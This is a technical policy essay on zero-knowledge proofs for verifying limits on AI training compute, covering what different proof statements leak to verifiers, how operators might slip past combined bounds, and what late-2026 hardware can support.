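An activity's share of compute spending can fall while the amount spent on it rises. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, at most 44 per cent of its compute spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A year later it spent $2.38 billion on serving, but the share had fallen to at most 27 per cent because total compute spending had grown from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Over the same period, spending on training,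 research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.93 billion. A rule limiting these uses to half of compute spending would still have allowed nearly $4.5 billion for them in the first half of 2026. These figures are in dollars, and the price of computation also changed, so the amounts of compute may have changed differently.

The drafter has to decide whether $Q$ includes idle capacity. If it does, an operator can buy chips, leave them switched off and use the larger total to justify more research. Counting only work done prevents that, but the operator could then run pointless serving jobs to raise the total. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum for outside customers, those jobs would at least need real customers.

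The AI Futures Project itself says a constant percentage would gain most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas the group wants the greatest delay when models are most capable and the risk is highest. It therefore recommends adjusting the shares as evaluators measure what the models can do. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would move resources out of automated AI research only if that research crossed thresholds for severe risk.

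A cap on the share also doesn't control how an operator divides its allowance among models. An operator with the example fleet could stay within 10 per cent for a year and use the whole allowance for one run of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cankaya doubts that either a model's total FLOP or the split between training and serving is enough to catch covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every job. Cankaya is concerned with rival governments whose companies cooperate with them. The share proposals start with companies whose own government can send in auditors, question staff and punish false reports, and a less detailed statement can still be useful there.

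## What each statement reveals to the verifier

A more detailed statement also tells the verifier more about the operator, even if the proof is zero-knowledge. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that a zero-knowledge proof hides only the inputs its designer marked as private. The verifier still sees the claim, the public inputs, and whether and when a proof arrived. The claim alone can reveal private information. In an occupational-health example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), an employer or licensing body checks an AI system's claim about a worker. If the claim is that the worker is unfit to fly, the employer learns something about the worker's health, even though the health records stay hidden.

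Leakage is everything a verifier can infer from the statement, its public inputs, the timing of the proofs and any missing proofs. Cryptographers make part of this precise with an imaginary program called a simulator. In *ObliDB* (2017), a database that hides which records a query touches, the simulator receives only the table sizes and the query plan, and from these it can produce a log of memory accesses that nobody can tell from a real one. An observer therefore learns nothing from a real log beyond the table sizes and the query plan.

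For the simplest compute proof, the simulator would receive the list of chips, the number of epochs, the bound and the verdict. It could replace the sealed readings with random group elements, because the random number in a Pedersen commitment makes every group element equally likely. The range proof can be simulated too, so the proof reveals only the four items the simulator received. But the verifier can combine them with satellite pictures, electricity bills and news reports, and the simulator argument doesn't cover what the verifier might conclude from the combination.

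*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system for commercial language-model services, lists what it reveals: the usage counts on each request, the dates of model updates, upper limits on the model's size and a public log of outages. The usage counts reveal the length of the model's hidden reasoning, but the services already report that number. The machine that makes a proof can also leak information through its timing and power use, which *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system for language models, explicitly excludes from its guarantee.

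### What one verdict tells

From the chip list alone, the verifier knows the example fleet did between zero and 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. A verdict narrows that range by an amount that depends on the bound.

| Bound for thirty days | Average speed if the proof is valid | Average speed if no valid proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 | at most 96% of full speed | 96 to 100% |
| 10^25 | at most 39% | 39 to 100% |
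| 10^24 | at most 4% | 4 to 100% |

If the bound is close to the fleet's capacity, a valid proof reveals almost nothing about the operator, but a failure reveals that the fleet ran at nearly full capacity all month. If the bound is low, a valid proof reveals a lot and a failure reveals very little.

Some of this leakage is the purpose of the proof. A verifier can't be assured that the total was at most 10^25 FLOP without learning that fact. Whoever drafts the statement can only try to keep it from revealing anything more.

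### The formulations compared

A cap on each chip's speed reveals the most detail. For the example fleet, the verifier sees 10,000 verdicts a month, each listed with the chip's identity. By comparing one month's list with the next, it can see purchases, sales and breakdowns. If 7,000 chips fail and 3,000 pass, it also learns how the operator divides its machines between heavy and light work.

Totals for each cluster also show which chips share a site. In the earlier example, none of the three clusters of about 3,333 chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in thirty days on its own, so their proofs don't show how much the operator used them. The verifier still learns which chips are at each site. A single total for the operator gives more assurance without revealing how the chips are grouped.

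A fixed window produces one verdict per period and doesn't show how the work was spread within it. A sliding window adds a limit on all other thirty-day stretches, and a leaky bucket also limits short bursts. An operator that always passes under the shallow bucket shows that its fleet never ran at full speed for more than 1.9 days at a stretch. If that bucket starts empty and overflows in the 46th hour, the verifier can infer that the fleet ran at 98.9 per cent of full speed or more throughout, because a slower pace would not have filled the bucket by then, and so learns the hour when a large job began.

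A lifetime total reveals more as the chips age. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the example fleet's proofs reveal nothing about use for the first 116 days. After a year they show that average use since purchase was at most 32 per cent, and after five years at most 6 per cent. Licences can reveal use faster than proofs, because the regulator can estimate how long each chip was switched on from the dates of its requests for new licences.

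With a total for each training run, the verifier learns how many runs there were, when they started and how long they lasted. It also sees runs that stopped early, which may be failed experiments.

A proof that accounts for all chip time reveals the mix of uses, even if the verifier sees only inequalities. A company that proves it met both of the AI Futures Project's minimums has shown that customers got 70 to 75 per cent of chip time, safety research 25 to 30 per cent and capabilities research at most 5 per cent.

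| Statement | Public inputs | What valid proofs add | What a failure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each chip | number and identity of the chips | no chip averaged more than the cap | which chips were busy |
| Total for each cluster | the same, and which chips share a site | each site stayed under the bound | which site was busy |
| Fixed window | number and identity of the chips | a limit on each period | the period of heavy use |
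| Sliding window | the same | a limit on every thirty-day stretch | the hour of the crossing, and the total at that hour |
| Leaky bucket | the same | limits on bursts and on the long-run average | the hour of the overflow, and sometimes when heavy use began |
| Lifetime total | the same, and purchase dates | a falling ceiling on average use | the date the total reached the cap |
| Total for each run | number, dates and length of runs | each run stayed under its bound | which run grew too large |
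| Accounting | number of receipts, and their categories if public | limits on the mix of uses | unexplained time or an oversized run |

### A failed proof followed by a valid one

The sliding window leaks most when its verdict changes. Suppose an operator of the example fleet proves once a day, with daily epochs, that the last thirty days held at most 10^25 FLOP. It can't produce a valid proof on day 44, but it can on day 45. Between the two proofs the window lost day 15 and gained day 45:

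$$V(45) = V(44) - c(15) + c(45)$$

Since $V(44)$ is above the bound and $V(45)$ is not, $c(15)$ must be larger than $c(45)$. The verifier learns that the fleet did more work on day 15 than on day 45.

Outside information turns this comparison into a number. Suppose the company has published customer figures which imply that serving took at least 30 per cent of the fleet's capacity on day 45, or 2.59 × 10^23 FLOP. The fleet then did between 2.59 × 10^23 and 8.64 × 10^23 FLOP on day 15, because it can't do more than 8.64 × 10^23 in a day. The total for the window is also much easier to pin down:

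$$V(45) \;>\; 10^{25} - 8.64 \times 10^{23} + 2.59 \times 10^{23} \;\approx\; 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

The thirty-day total is therefore between 9.4 × 10^24 and 10^25, so the average speed was between 36 and 39 per cent of the maximum. The statement was meant to reveal only whether the average speed was above or below 39 per cent.

With hourly proofs, a change of verdict reveals the operator's average speed even without the customer figures. The total can change by at most one hour's peak output, 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, between proofs, so the verifier learns the average speed to within 0.14 percentage points. An operator that obeys a hard cap never produces such a change. But if crossing the line is lawful and only brings extra duties, an operator may cross it several times a year, revealing its average speed each time.

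### Several bounds on one total

A verifier that is allowed to choose the bounds can get the same accuracy without waiting for a crossing. If the example fleet ran at 30 per cent of capacity for thirty days, the verifier could narrow its estimate by requesting a series of proofs, each with a bound halfway between the limits it had already established.

| Bound, as a share of capacity | Valid proof? | What the verifier knows afterwards |
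|---|---|---|
| 50% | yes | 0 to 50% |
| 25% | no | 25 to 50% |
| 37.5% | yes | 25 to 37.5% |
| 31.3% | yes | 25 to 31.3% |
| 28.1% | no | 28.1 to 31.3% |
| 29.7% | no | 29.7 to 31.3% |
| 30.5% | yes | 29.7 to 30.5% |

A verifier who can repeatedly ask whether the total is below a threshold of its choosing can find the total by bisection, even though every individual proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. It needs seven questions to find the total to within 1 per cent of capacity, and would need 85 to find it to the last FLOP.

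*Spruce* (2026), a system for searching private documents on someone else's servers, deals with a similar leak. A binary search for a suitable results cut-off tries a series of public cut-offs and discloses how many documents fall under each. The paper compares this with a method that discloses only the final cut-off and results. If both methods end with the same result, the second leaks strictly less.

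A bisection can happen without anyone planning it. An operator might prove its monthly total against 10^25 FLOP for one regulator and fail to prove it against 10^24 for a treaty body. If the two share these results, they learn that the example fleet averaged between 4 and 39 per cent of full speed. The same can happen if a legislature lowers the threshold and then asks operators to prove last year's total again. Answers about overlapping sets of chips also reveal more in combination. A verifier that bisects the total for a whole fleet, and then the total without one building, learns roughly how much compute that building used.

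### The public counter in a training proof

Peigné and colleagues keep the specification, parameters and data private in their design. Their appendix lists the public items: the training settings, the length of the run, the roots of the hash trees, the network tap's tags, the sizes of the proofs, the sampled positions and the verdict. They acknowledge that the auditor can still infer the number of layers and the rough scale of the model, and argue that existing regulation already makes developers disclose both.

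The running total $F(t)$ is also public, and it reveals more than the scale. In the imaginary run with 100 billion parameters, the counter rises by 6 × 10^18 FLOP at every step. Dividing by 6 gives the number of parameters times the number of tokens per step, or 10^18. An auditor who guesses that a step uses about 10 million tokens can then estimate that the model has about 100 billion parameters.

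From there the auditor can estimate the width of the layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, so its parameter count is about 12 times the number of layers times the width squared. If the hidden model has 80 layers and similar proportions, its width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^{11}}{12 \times 80}} \approx 10{,}200$$

The estimate would be wrong for a model with unusual proportions, but the specification was supposed to keep this number private.

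Dates reveal still more. If the run performs 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 26 days, the developer's machines averaged 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Any gap in the chain of hashes shows when the machines broke down and for how long. The commitments go to a public ledger, so competitors can read all this as easily as the regulator can.

The developer can keep the running total private by publishing a commitment to $F(t)$, instead of the number itself, at each step that it proves. The program inside the proof takes the earlier total as a private input, checks it against the earlier commitment, adds the compute used in the steps since then, compares the result with $F_{\max}$ and outputs a new commitment. Each commitment needs a fresh random number, because otherwise the auditor could hash plausible totals until one matched. This change adds almost nothing to the proof, since one hash of the kind used inside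 it takes about 75 constraints, compared with 2.6 × 10^13 for the proof of a full training step at Llama's scale.

A tight bound reveals roughly how much compute each step used, even if the counter is sealed. The auditor can count 1.5 million steps in the chain and read the public maximum of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each step therefore took at most 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP, only 6 per cent above the true figure. An auditor who knows that developers like to set the maximum just above their plans learns almost as much as from an unsealed counter. If every developer instead used the legal threshold as the maximum, the auditor couldn't tell a model that came close to it from one that used a tenth as much.

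The time a developer takes to answer is another clue to the model's size. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving a full step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and a smaller model would take less. Proof size reveals less, because the design compresses every proof to about 200 kilobytes. The privacy argument covers only proofs made one after another in a single audit, not several audits running at once, which a developer would face if three governments each sent an auditor.

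### Missing and voluntary proofs

The verifier can't tell whether an operator that sends no proof is unable to prove the statement or unwilling to. Peigné and colleagues count a late proof, a withdrawal after the auditor has chosen its samples, and a step the developer can't reproduce all as non-compliance. Otherwise, a developer that expected to fail on a chosen sample could claim a disk failure and hope that the next sample was one it could pass. As a result, an honest developer with a real disk failure looks the same as one that is cheating.

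*FlashProve-Next* separates the two cases with a public log of outages, which must apply equally to every customer in a group, and with public codes for refusing a request. A compute regulator could similarly ask operators to declare outages before a proof is due. But the log would itself reveal information, and the War on the Rocks article warns that patterns of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is.

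If proofs are voluntary, silence is informative even when most operators comply. Suppose 40 of 100 operators are over the bound, so each has a 40 per cent chance of being over before anyone offers a proof. If 54 of the 60 compliant operators then send proofs, 46 operators stay silent, and 40 of those (87 per cent) are over. The six compliant operators that stayed silent, perhaps because they care most about privacy, now look 87 per cent likely to be over the bound.

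Operators reveal even more if they can choose their own bounds. A company that used 10 per cent of its capacity can prove a bound of 10 per cent. A company that used 20 per cent then has to prove a bound of 20, or the verifier will group it with those at 30 and above. Each operator has a reason to prove the lowest bound it can, so they all end up disclosing their totals even though nobody asked for them.

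Iraq is the most serious case of a verifier misreading a refusal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had no weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

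### Remedies and what they cost

Fixed schedules remove most of the information in timing. Every operator sends its proof on the same day, whatever happened during the period, and the verifier allows the same time for every answer. The operator has to keep proving when its chips are idle, but this is a small burden. The delay is a bigger drawback. If proofs arrive once a month, the example fleet can do up to 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP before the verifier learns of a violation, and the run may already be over.

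Dummy entries can hide the number of chips. A commitment to zero looks like any other and doesn't change the total, so an operator with 10,000 chips could submit 16,384 readings every hour, which is 64 per cent more for the verifier to check. The operator can't be allowed to make the dummies itself, because it could put negative numbers in them. The body that runs the chip register would have to issue them, and would still know the true number of chips.

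Hiding the size of the fleet also makes the bound stricter, because the allowance for meter error grows with the number of chips. With an error of 2 per cent of capacity and a threshold of 10^25, the highest safe bound falls from 9.5 × 10^24 to 9.2 × 10^24 if the verifier knows only that there are at most 16,384 chips.

Dummy training runs are harder to make because the network tap would record no traffic for a run that never happened. The developer would have to send meaningless data between its servers for weeks. Instead of using dummy runs, the proof could check the tap's tags privately, but this would require redesigning the tap's part of the protocol.

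The regulator can prevent bisection by setting one bound for everyone in advance and applying changes only to future readings, but it then can't follow up a suspicion with a narrower question. A compromise is to allow a fixed number of extra questions. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight cases, so on average they can't narrow the range for the example fleet's thirty-day total much below an eighth of its capacity, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

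A joint verdict gives one answer for many bounds. If the operator passes, this hides nothing, because a valid joint proof means that every bound held. If the operator fails, the joint verdict protects it, because the verifier doesn't learn which of the 720 hourly windows exceeded its bound and can't use a change of verdict to work out the total. But the verifier then has to respond to a failure it can't identify. A company with one faulty meter gets the same answer as a company with a secret training run, and will probably have to disclose more to clear itself.

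None of these remedies removes information that the verifier has already stored. The War on the Rocks article points out that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from today's data with future systems. Pedersen commitments are safe in this respect, since even unlimited computing power can't recover the readings inside them. The privacy of Peigné and colleagues' proofs is weaker, because it assumes that nobody can solve certain hard computing problems. Chip lists, dates and verdicts have no protection. A treaty could require the verifier to delete them after a set time, but the operator would have to trust the verifier to do so.

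### Assurance and exposure

The arms-control version of this problem is older than computer chips. Monitoring that shows a rival is complying also shows other things about it, and Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason that arms-control agreements are rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. A deal without any inspections is possible only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

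Here $\lambda$ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, $\tau$ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, and $S$ is what the two sides together save by having a deal. The cheater gains $G$ if it succeeds and loses $k$ by trying, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, and the right side is its expected gain.

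With hypothetical values of 0.95 for $\delta$, 0.1 for $\lambda$, 2 for $S$, 6 for $G$ and 0.05 for $k$, the deal holds if $\tau$ is at least 0.19. If spies and satellites catch only a tenth of attempts to cheat, the states need inspections to raise $\tau$ to that level. But inspections also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and if the improvement is too large, that state will break the deal and use its advantage. No deal is possible if every inspection regime strict enough to deter cheating reveals too much.

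Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses and France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was militarily inferior. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the inspections would expose little.

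The War on the Rocks article argues that AI makes the trade-off worse. Better analysis helps a verifier find forbidden training runs, but it also helps the verifier use harmless compliance data to infer, for example, how often a laboratory runs experiments. Any remaining doubt gives domestic opponents of an agreement a reason to demand more monitoring. In a compute treaty, that pressure would probably lead to extra questions after an ambiguous failure, which is how a bisection starts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute, and recommends privacy-preserving technology and an exemption for small-scale computing.

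One reply is that a cryptographic proof changes this tradeoff by letting the operator control what it reveals. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman judges a monitoring technology partly by whether it allows "demonstrable control over information". A human inspector's promise to ignore what she sees on the way to the server room provides no such control, whereas an operator that sends a zero-knowledge proof knows in advance exactly which data leave the building. The War on the Rocks article makes this idea a requirement, called filterability: the inspected party must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The article regards it as conjecture whether compute monitoring can meet that standard against a hostile state.

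The trade-off also matters less when a statement is badly chosen, because a better statement can improve both assurance and secrecy. Separate totals for each cluster reveal more than a single total for the operator and give less assurance, so the drafter should replace them. The same goes for a public counter when a sealed one would do. The drafter has to choose between assurance and secrecy only after fixing such problems, and states may choose differently. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. States that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to accept light monitoring, while those that expected to be deceived take the risk of intensive verification.

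However, the proof is only one of the things a verifier needs. Someone also has to check the counters for tampering, keep the register of chips and look for data centres that aren't on it. Inspectors inside a building can see its layout, cooling and staff, however little the proofs reveal. A more private range proof will not persuade a state that refuses inspectors for the reasons Iraq did. The proof helps more when both sides already accept a register and occasional visits, and the operator objects only to handing over its logs.

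## Joining several bounds in one proof

The formulations so far leave gaps in different places, so a drafter can put several of them into one statement. For the example fleet, a combined statement could have three parts: a leaky bucket over all registered chips, a cap on each declared run together with its lineage, and an account of chip time that closes to within a stated remainder. The prover has to show that all of these hold:

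$$b(t) \ge b(t-1) + c(t) - \rho e, \qquad 0 \le b(t) \le \sigma \qquad \text{for every epoch } t$$

$$\sum_{v \in A(r)} F(v) \;\le\; B \qquad \text{for every declared run } r$$

$$\sum_j a_j + I + U = N\,T, \qquad U \le u\,N\,T$$

Suppose the bucket holds 10^25 FLOP and drains 10^25 FLOP every thirty days. The cap $B$ on a run and its lineage is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the account covers 300 days and leaves at most 1 per cent of chip time unexplained.

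The parts of the proof must use the same sealed readings and receipts, or an operator could use one set of figures for the bucket and another for the account. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) joins conditions in this way for a narrower task. One certificate establishes that a developer fine-tuned a model only on permitted data, without skipping or reordering updates, and kept to its declared settings and quotas. If any of these conditions is broken, the proof fails.

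### What still passes

With only the bucket, an operator could pace a single run. Over 300 days the bucket allows its size plus ten months of drain:

$$10^{25} + 10 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run cap limits a declared model to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't apply to undeclared runs. The account limits those to the unexplained 1 per cent of chip time. This equals the whole fleet running for three days, or 100 chips running for all 300 days, and provides at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

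The account also depends on truthful labels. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for serving and 20 per cent for training, while using all of it to train one model. The bucket counts all work, whatever its label, so this developer still can't exceed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The bucket would also delay the developer from reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP from day 116 to day 270.

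| What the operator does | Most compute that passes in 300 days |
|---|---|
| All work on registered chips | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| One declared model with its lineage | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| The same model, continued secretly in unexplained time | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Fifteen separate models, each at the cap | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| One model, with its training labelled as serving | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| One model, continued secretly in unexplained time and on 100 unregistered chips | 1.2 × 10^25 |

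The last row exceeds the European threshold because all three parts rely on the same chip register, so none of them can make up for a chip missing from it. The table also covers only one accounting period. A second period would bring the secretly continued model to 1.2 × 10^25, unless the verifier carries the old remainder forward or makes the operator explain it first.

An operator can also break a lineage by leaving out the compute used to produce its input files, which *Technical Options* calls FLOP "laundering". The paper suggests recording a hash and the size of all incoming data alongside the FLOP counts, which would take about 30 megabytes for a million sources. The verifier could then ask about a suspicious file, but the log would not show how much compute produced it.

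### Changing one setting at a time

Suppose five honest operators each have a fleet like the example. Two only serve users, one at a steady 25 per cent of full speed and the other at a steady 45 per cent. Two are developers that average 30 per cent, one with a model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The fifth is a research centre that also averages 30 per cent, but its patchy records leave 1.5 per cent of chip time unexplained, compared with 0.8 per cent for the other four.

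| Setting | Most in one lineage if labels are true | Most in one lineage if labels are false | Honest operators refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 45% service, 8 × 10^24 developer, research centre |
| Drain halved | 9.6 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 | all five |
| Drain doubled | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 developer, research centre |
| Remainder 0.5% | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | all five |
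| Remainder 2% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 45% service, 8 × 10^24 developer |
| Run cap 5 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | all except the 25% service |
| Run cap 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 45% service, research centre |

The drain rate matters only as a safeguard against false labels, and it is a restrictive one. Halving it would rule out even the service at 25 per cent, whose bucket would overflow on day 203.

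The run cap and the compute that could fit in the unexplained remainder must together stay within one total. Each percentage point of unexplained time on this fleet lowers the cap by 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a drafter wants to allow a 2 per cent remainder and keep the total below 10^25 FLOP, the cap has to fall to 4.8 × 10^24, and both developers would fail. With a cap of 9 × 10^24, no more than 0.39 per cent of the time can be unexplained.

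Some of these refusals are avoidable. The usage counters keep running during unexplained hours, so the proof could cap the FLOP recorded in those hours at 2.6 × 10^24 instead of capping the hours themselves. The research centre did about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in its unexplained hours and would pass, while a cheat could hide no more work than before. Operators that run only simulations could also leave the bucket if they had the receipt Petrie and colleagues describe, which certifies that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month.

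The proof could also compare the counters with the receipts in explained hours to catch hidden work run alongside a declared job, but this would give honest operators a new way to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer may declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated calculations to save memory. At that ratio, the developer with the 6 × 10^24 model would have 3 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, which is over the limit. Its receipts would need to list repeated work separately, and the verifier would need a rule for how much claimed repetition to accept.

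### One verdict for three parts

Three separate proofs have eight possible outcomes, since each can exist or not, while a joint proof has only two. If all the bounds hold, both approaches establish them, but separate proofs may disclose more. For example, if each run has its own sealed total, the verifier can count the runs. A joint proof can take the run totals as hidden inputs. To hide the number of runs, the drafter could give every operator 64 places for runs and have the operator fill the unused ones with zeros. This would not work if the developer also published a hash chain for each run.

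Joining the bounds causes problems when the proof fails. Suppose that in a given period the chance of an honest mistake or a violation is 3 per cent for the bucket, 1 per cent for the run cap and 10 per cent for the account, all independent. The joint proof then fails 13.6 per cent of the time, and only about one failure in fourteen involves the run cap. A verifier that investigates every failure will spend most of its time on bookkeeping, and one that gets used to failures may ignore an oversized run. An operator that already knows its account won't close has little reason to respect the run cap for the rest of the period, unless the penalty depends on which part failed.

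A drafter can reduce this problem by joining only the parts whose failure calls for the same response. For instance, the bucket and the account could share one verdict, and the run cap could have a separate one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* lets a developer disclose a coarse counter later without revealing individual training examples. In a compute proof, an operator could similarly disclose the month's unexplained time and keep everything else sealed.

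### Broken meters, margins and appeals

The safest rule for a broken meter is again to assume the chip ran at full speed and add the missing hours to the unexplained time. An operator then gains nothing by breaking meters on purpose. If repairs are quick, the rule adds little unexplained time. For example, if 5 per cent of meters fail each year and each takes ten days to replace, the missing hours come to 0.14 per cent of chip time. But if 1 per cent of the meters are always out of order, their missing hours use up the whole remainder.

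A more lenient rule might ignore the first three days each time a meter breaks. An operator could then break each of its 10,000 meters once in 300 days and gain 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of unmetered work, as much as the remainder.

Hardware faults can also make an honest developer's proof of a training run fail. Peigné and colleagues cite a rate of one silent error (a wrong result that the chip doesn't report) per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have 2 to 24 errors a day, and the 26-day run from earlier would have 62 to 624. If each error makes one training step impossible to reproduce, an auditor who samples 1,000 of the run's 1.5 million steps has a 4 to 34 per cent chance of picking at least one such step. The honest developer would then fail under the rules of Peigné and colleagues, who list telling these errors apart from deliberate changes as an open problem.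 They also note that a bug in the software that translates training code into a specification would make an honest developer's proof fail, but would never let a dishonest one pass.

Those failures call for some tolerance, but a margin that everyone knows about effectively raises the bound. A developer with a cap of 7 × 10^24 and a 5 per cent margin can plan for 7.35 × 10^24. Adding the unexplained remainder brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, which is still under the European threshold. With a 10 per cent margin, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, which exceeds it. A drafter should therefore subtract the margin from the bound before publishing the bound.

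For anything larger, the operator needs an appeal. It can't revise the sealed readings, so the appeal has to be about whether a meter was faulty or whether a receipt belongs to the job it names. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that follows a similar order. A developer commits to its training data and model and proves that the data produced the model, and auditors later ask questions about the same commitments. In a compute appeal, the operator could first prove that the run cap held, which answers the most serious suspicion without disclosing which other part failed. If that isn't enough, it could identify the failed part and let an engineer examine the meter. Each step reveals more, so the rules should fix the order and the deadlines before anyone fails.

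### A regulator who can order an audit

A national regulator can demand documents and question staff, so it needs less from the proof. According to the United Nations brief, the European Union, the United States and China already combine oversight bodies with self-reporting, but self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. A proof would give the regulator an inexpensive way to decide whom to audit.

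The bucket is the easiest part to leave out, because a busy service that overflowed it would not break any rule under the current laws. The regulator would keep the run cap and the account, ask for separate verdicts, and accept a larger remainder, because auditors can investigate unexplained hours. A developer that failed the run cap could disclose its records or accept the duties that apply above the threshold.

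Domestic rules can also use weaker meters. Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters in existing chips for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and keeping enclosed security processors for international verification. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack firmware and licence checks, while a state can open up chips in a laboratory or tamper with them at the factory. Peigné and colleagues make a similar distinction for network records. Network cards with signed firmware could produce the records on existing clusters, but a capable adversary would find it harder to subvert the auditor's own device on the cables.

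### Rival states

States that can't audit each other need every part of the proof, and they need the bucket most, because a government can order its companies to mislabel training. Accounting for enough of the chip time is also much harder at this scale. For a country with a million of the example chips, 1 per cent of chip time over 300 days is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep the unexplained remainder to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the country would have to explain all but 0.01 per cent of its chip time. Unless receipts become that reliable, a treaty can only rule out hidden runs much larger than the European threshold.

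A joint verdict suits rival states better than it suits a regulator, because each state worries about what the other would learn from a failure. The treaty would have to fix the response to a failure in advance, such as a set number of narrower questions, then a visit by neutral inspectors, then a right to suspend the limits. A procedure that relies on one state accusing another may never start. Peigné and colleagues note that no state has ever used the challenge mechanism in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

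AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that rivals don't need privacy-preserving proofs. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and compute records, and use chip sales records to look for hidden projects. It responds to worries about secrecy by arguing that states can already steal most of these secrets. Both governments would learn far more from such inspectors than the combined proof could establish, but they look unlikely to accept them for now. In September 2026, after agreeing with Xi Jinping on a channel for AI incidents, President Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

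Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Institute for Progress recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. A shared chip register would be a natural first step, but it may become harder to agree on. The American treasury secretary says China is ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it is still allowed to buy and is trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

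### What late-2026 hardware can support

| Part | Available in late 2026 | Still unbuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the bounds | commitments, range proofs and combined proofs | none |
| Bucket | cloud billing records, performance counters on existing chips | counters that resist a hostile owner |
| Run cap | developers' own estimates, limited replay of training records | proof of a full training run, proof of lineage |
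| Account | cloud records, prototypes that re-run samples of a model's answers | tamper-proof receipts covering all chip time |

The arithmetic is the most mature part. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a working program that proves a person wrote a text without disclosing how they typed it. The program seals a series of readings and proves that they lie within set ranges and in the right time order. Proving a one-hour session takes 23.4 seconds, and checking the 256-byte proof takes 8.2 milliseconds. At that speed, a month of hourly compute proofs would take under five hours to generate.

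One of its components needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates a secret and then has to destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. A regulator could run the setup itself. Rival states would have to either run it jointly, so that a forger would need the cooperation of every participant, or use slower proofs that need no setup.

The run cap is the furthest from ready. Besides Peigné and colleagues' design, *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording every training step in a compressed, signed transcript that a verifier can occasionally challenge. A geometric fingerprint of the model's parameters lets a later verifier link a saved copy to the record. This might help with lineage, where an ordinary hash fails after a trivial change, if the fingerprint also matches a model whose units the developer has reordered.

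Manifund's grant page *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) says a co-author of the Peigné design is still seeking affordable protocols for FLOP bounds. It says the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols that cost too much, or cheap ones that an attacker can defeat. Until that work succeeds, a regulator can combine the bucket and a rough account with the developer's own figures for each run, and audit those figures. Rival states have no such substitute for the run cap unless they admit inspectors.
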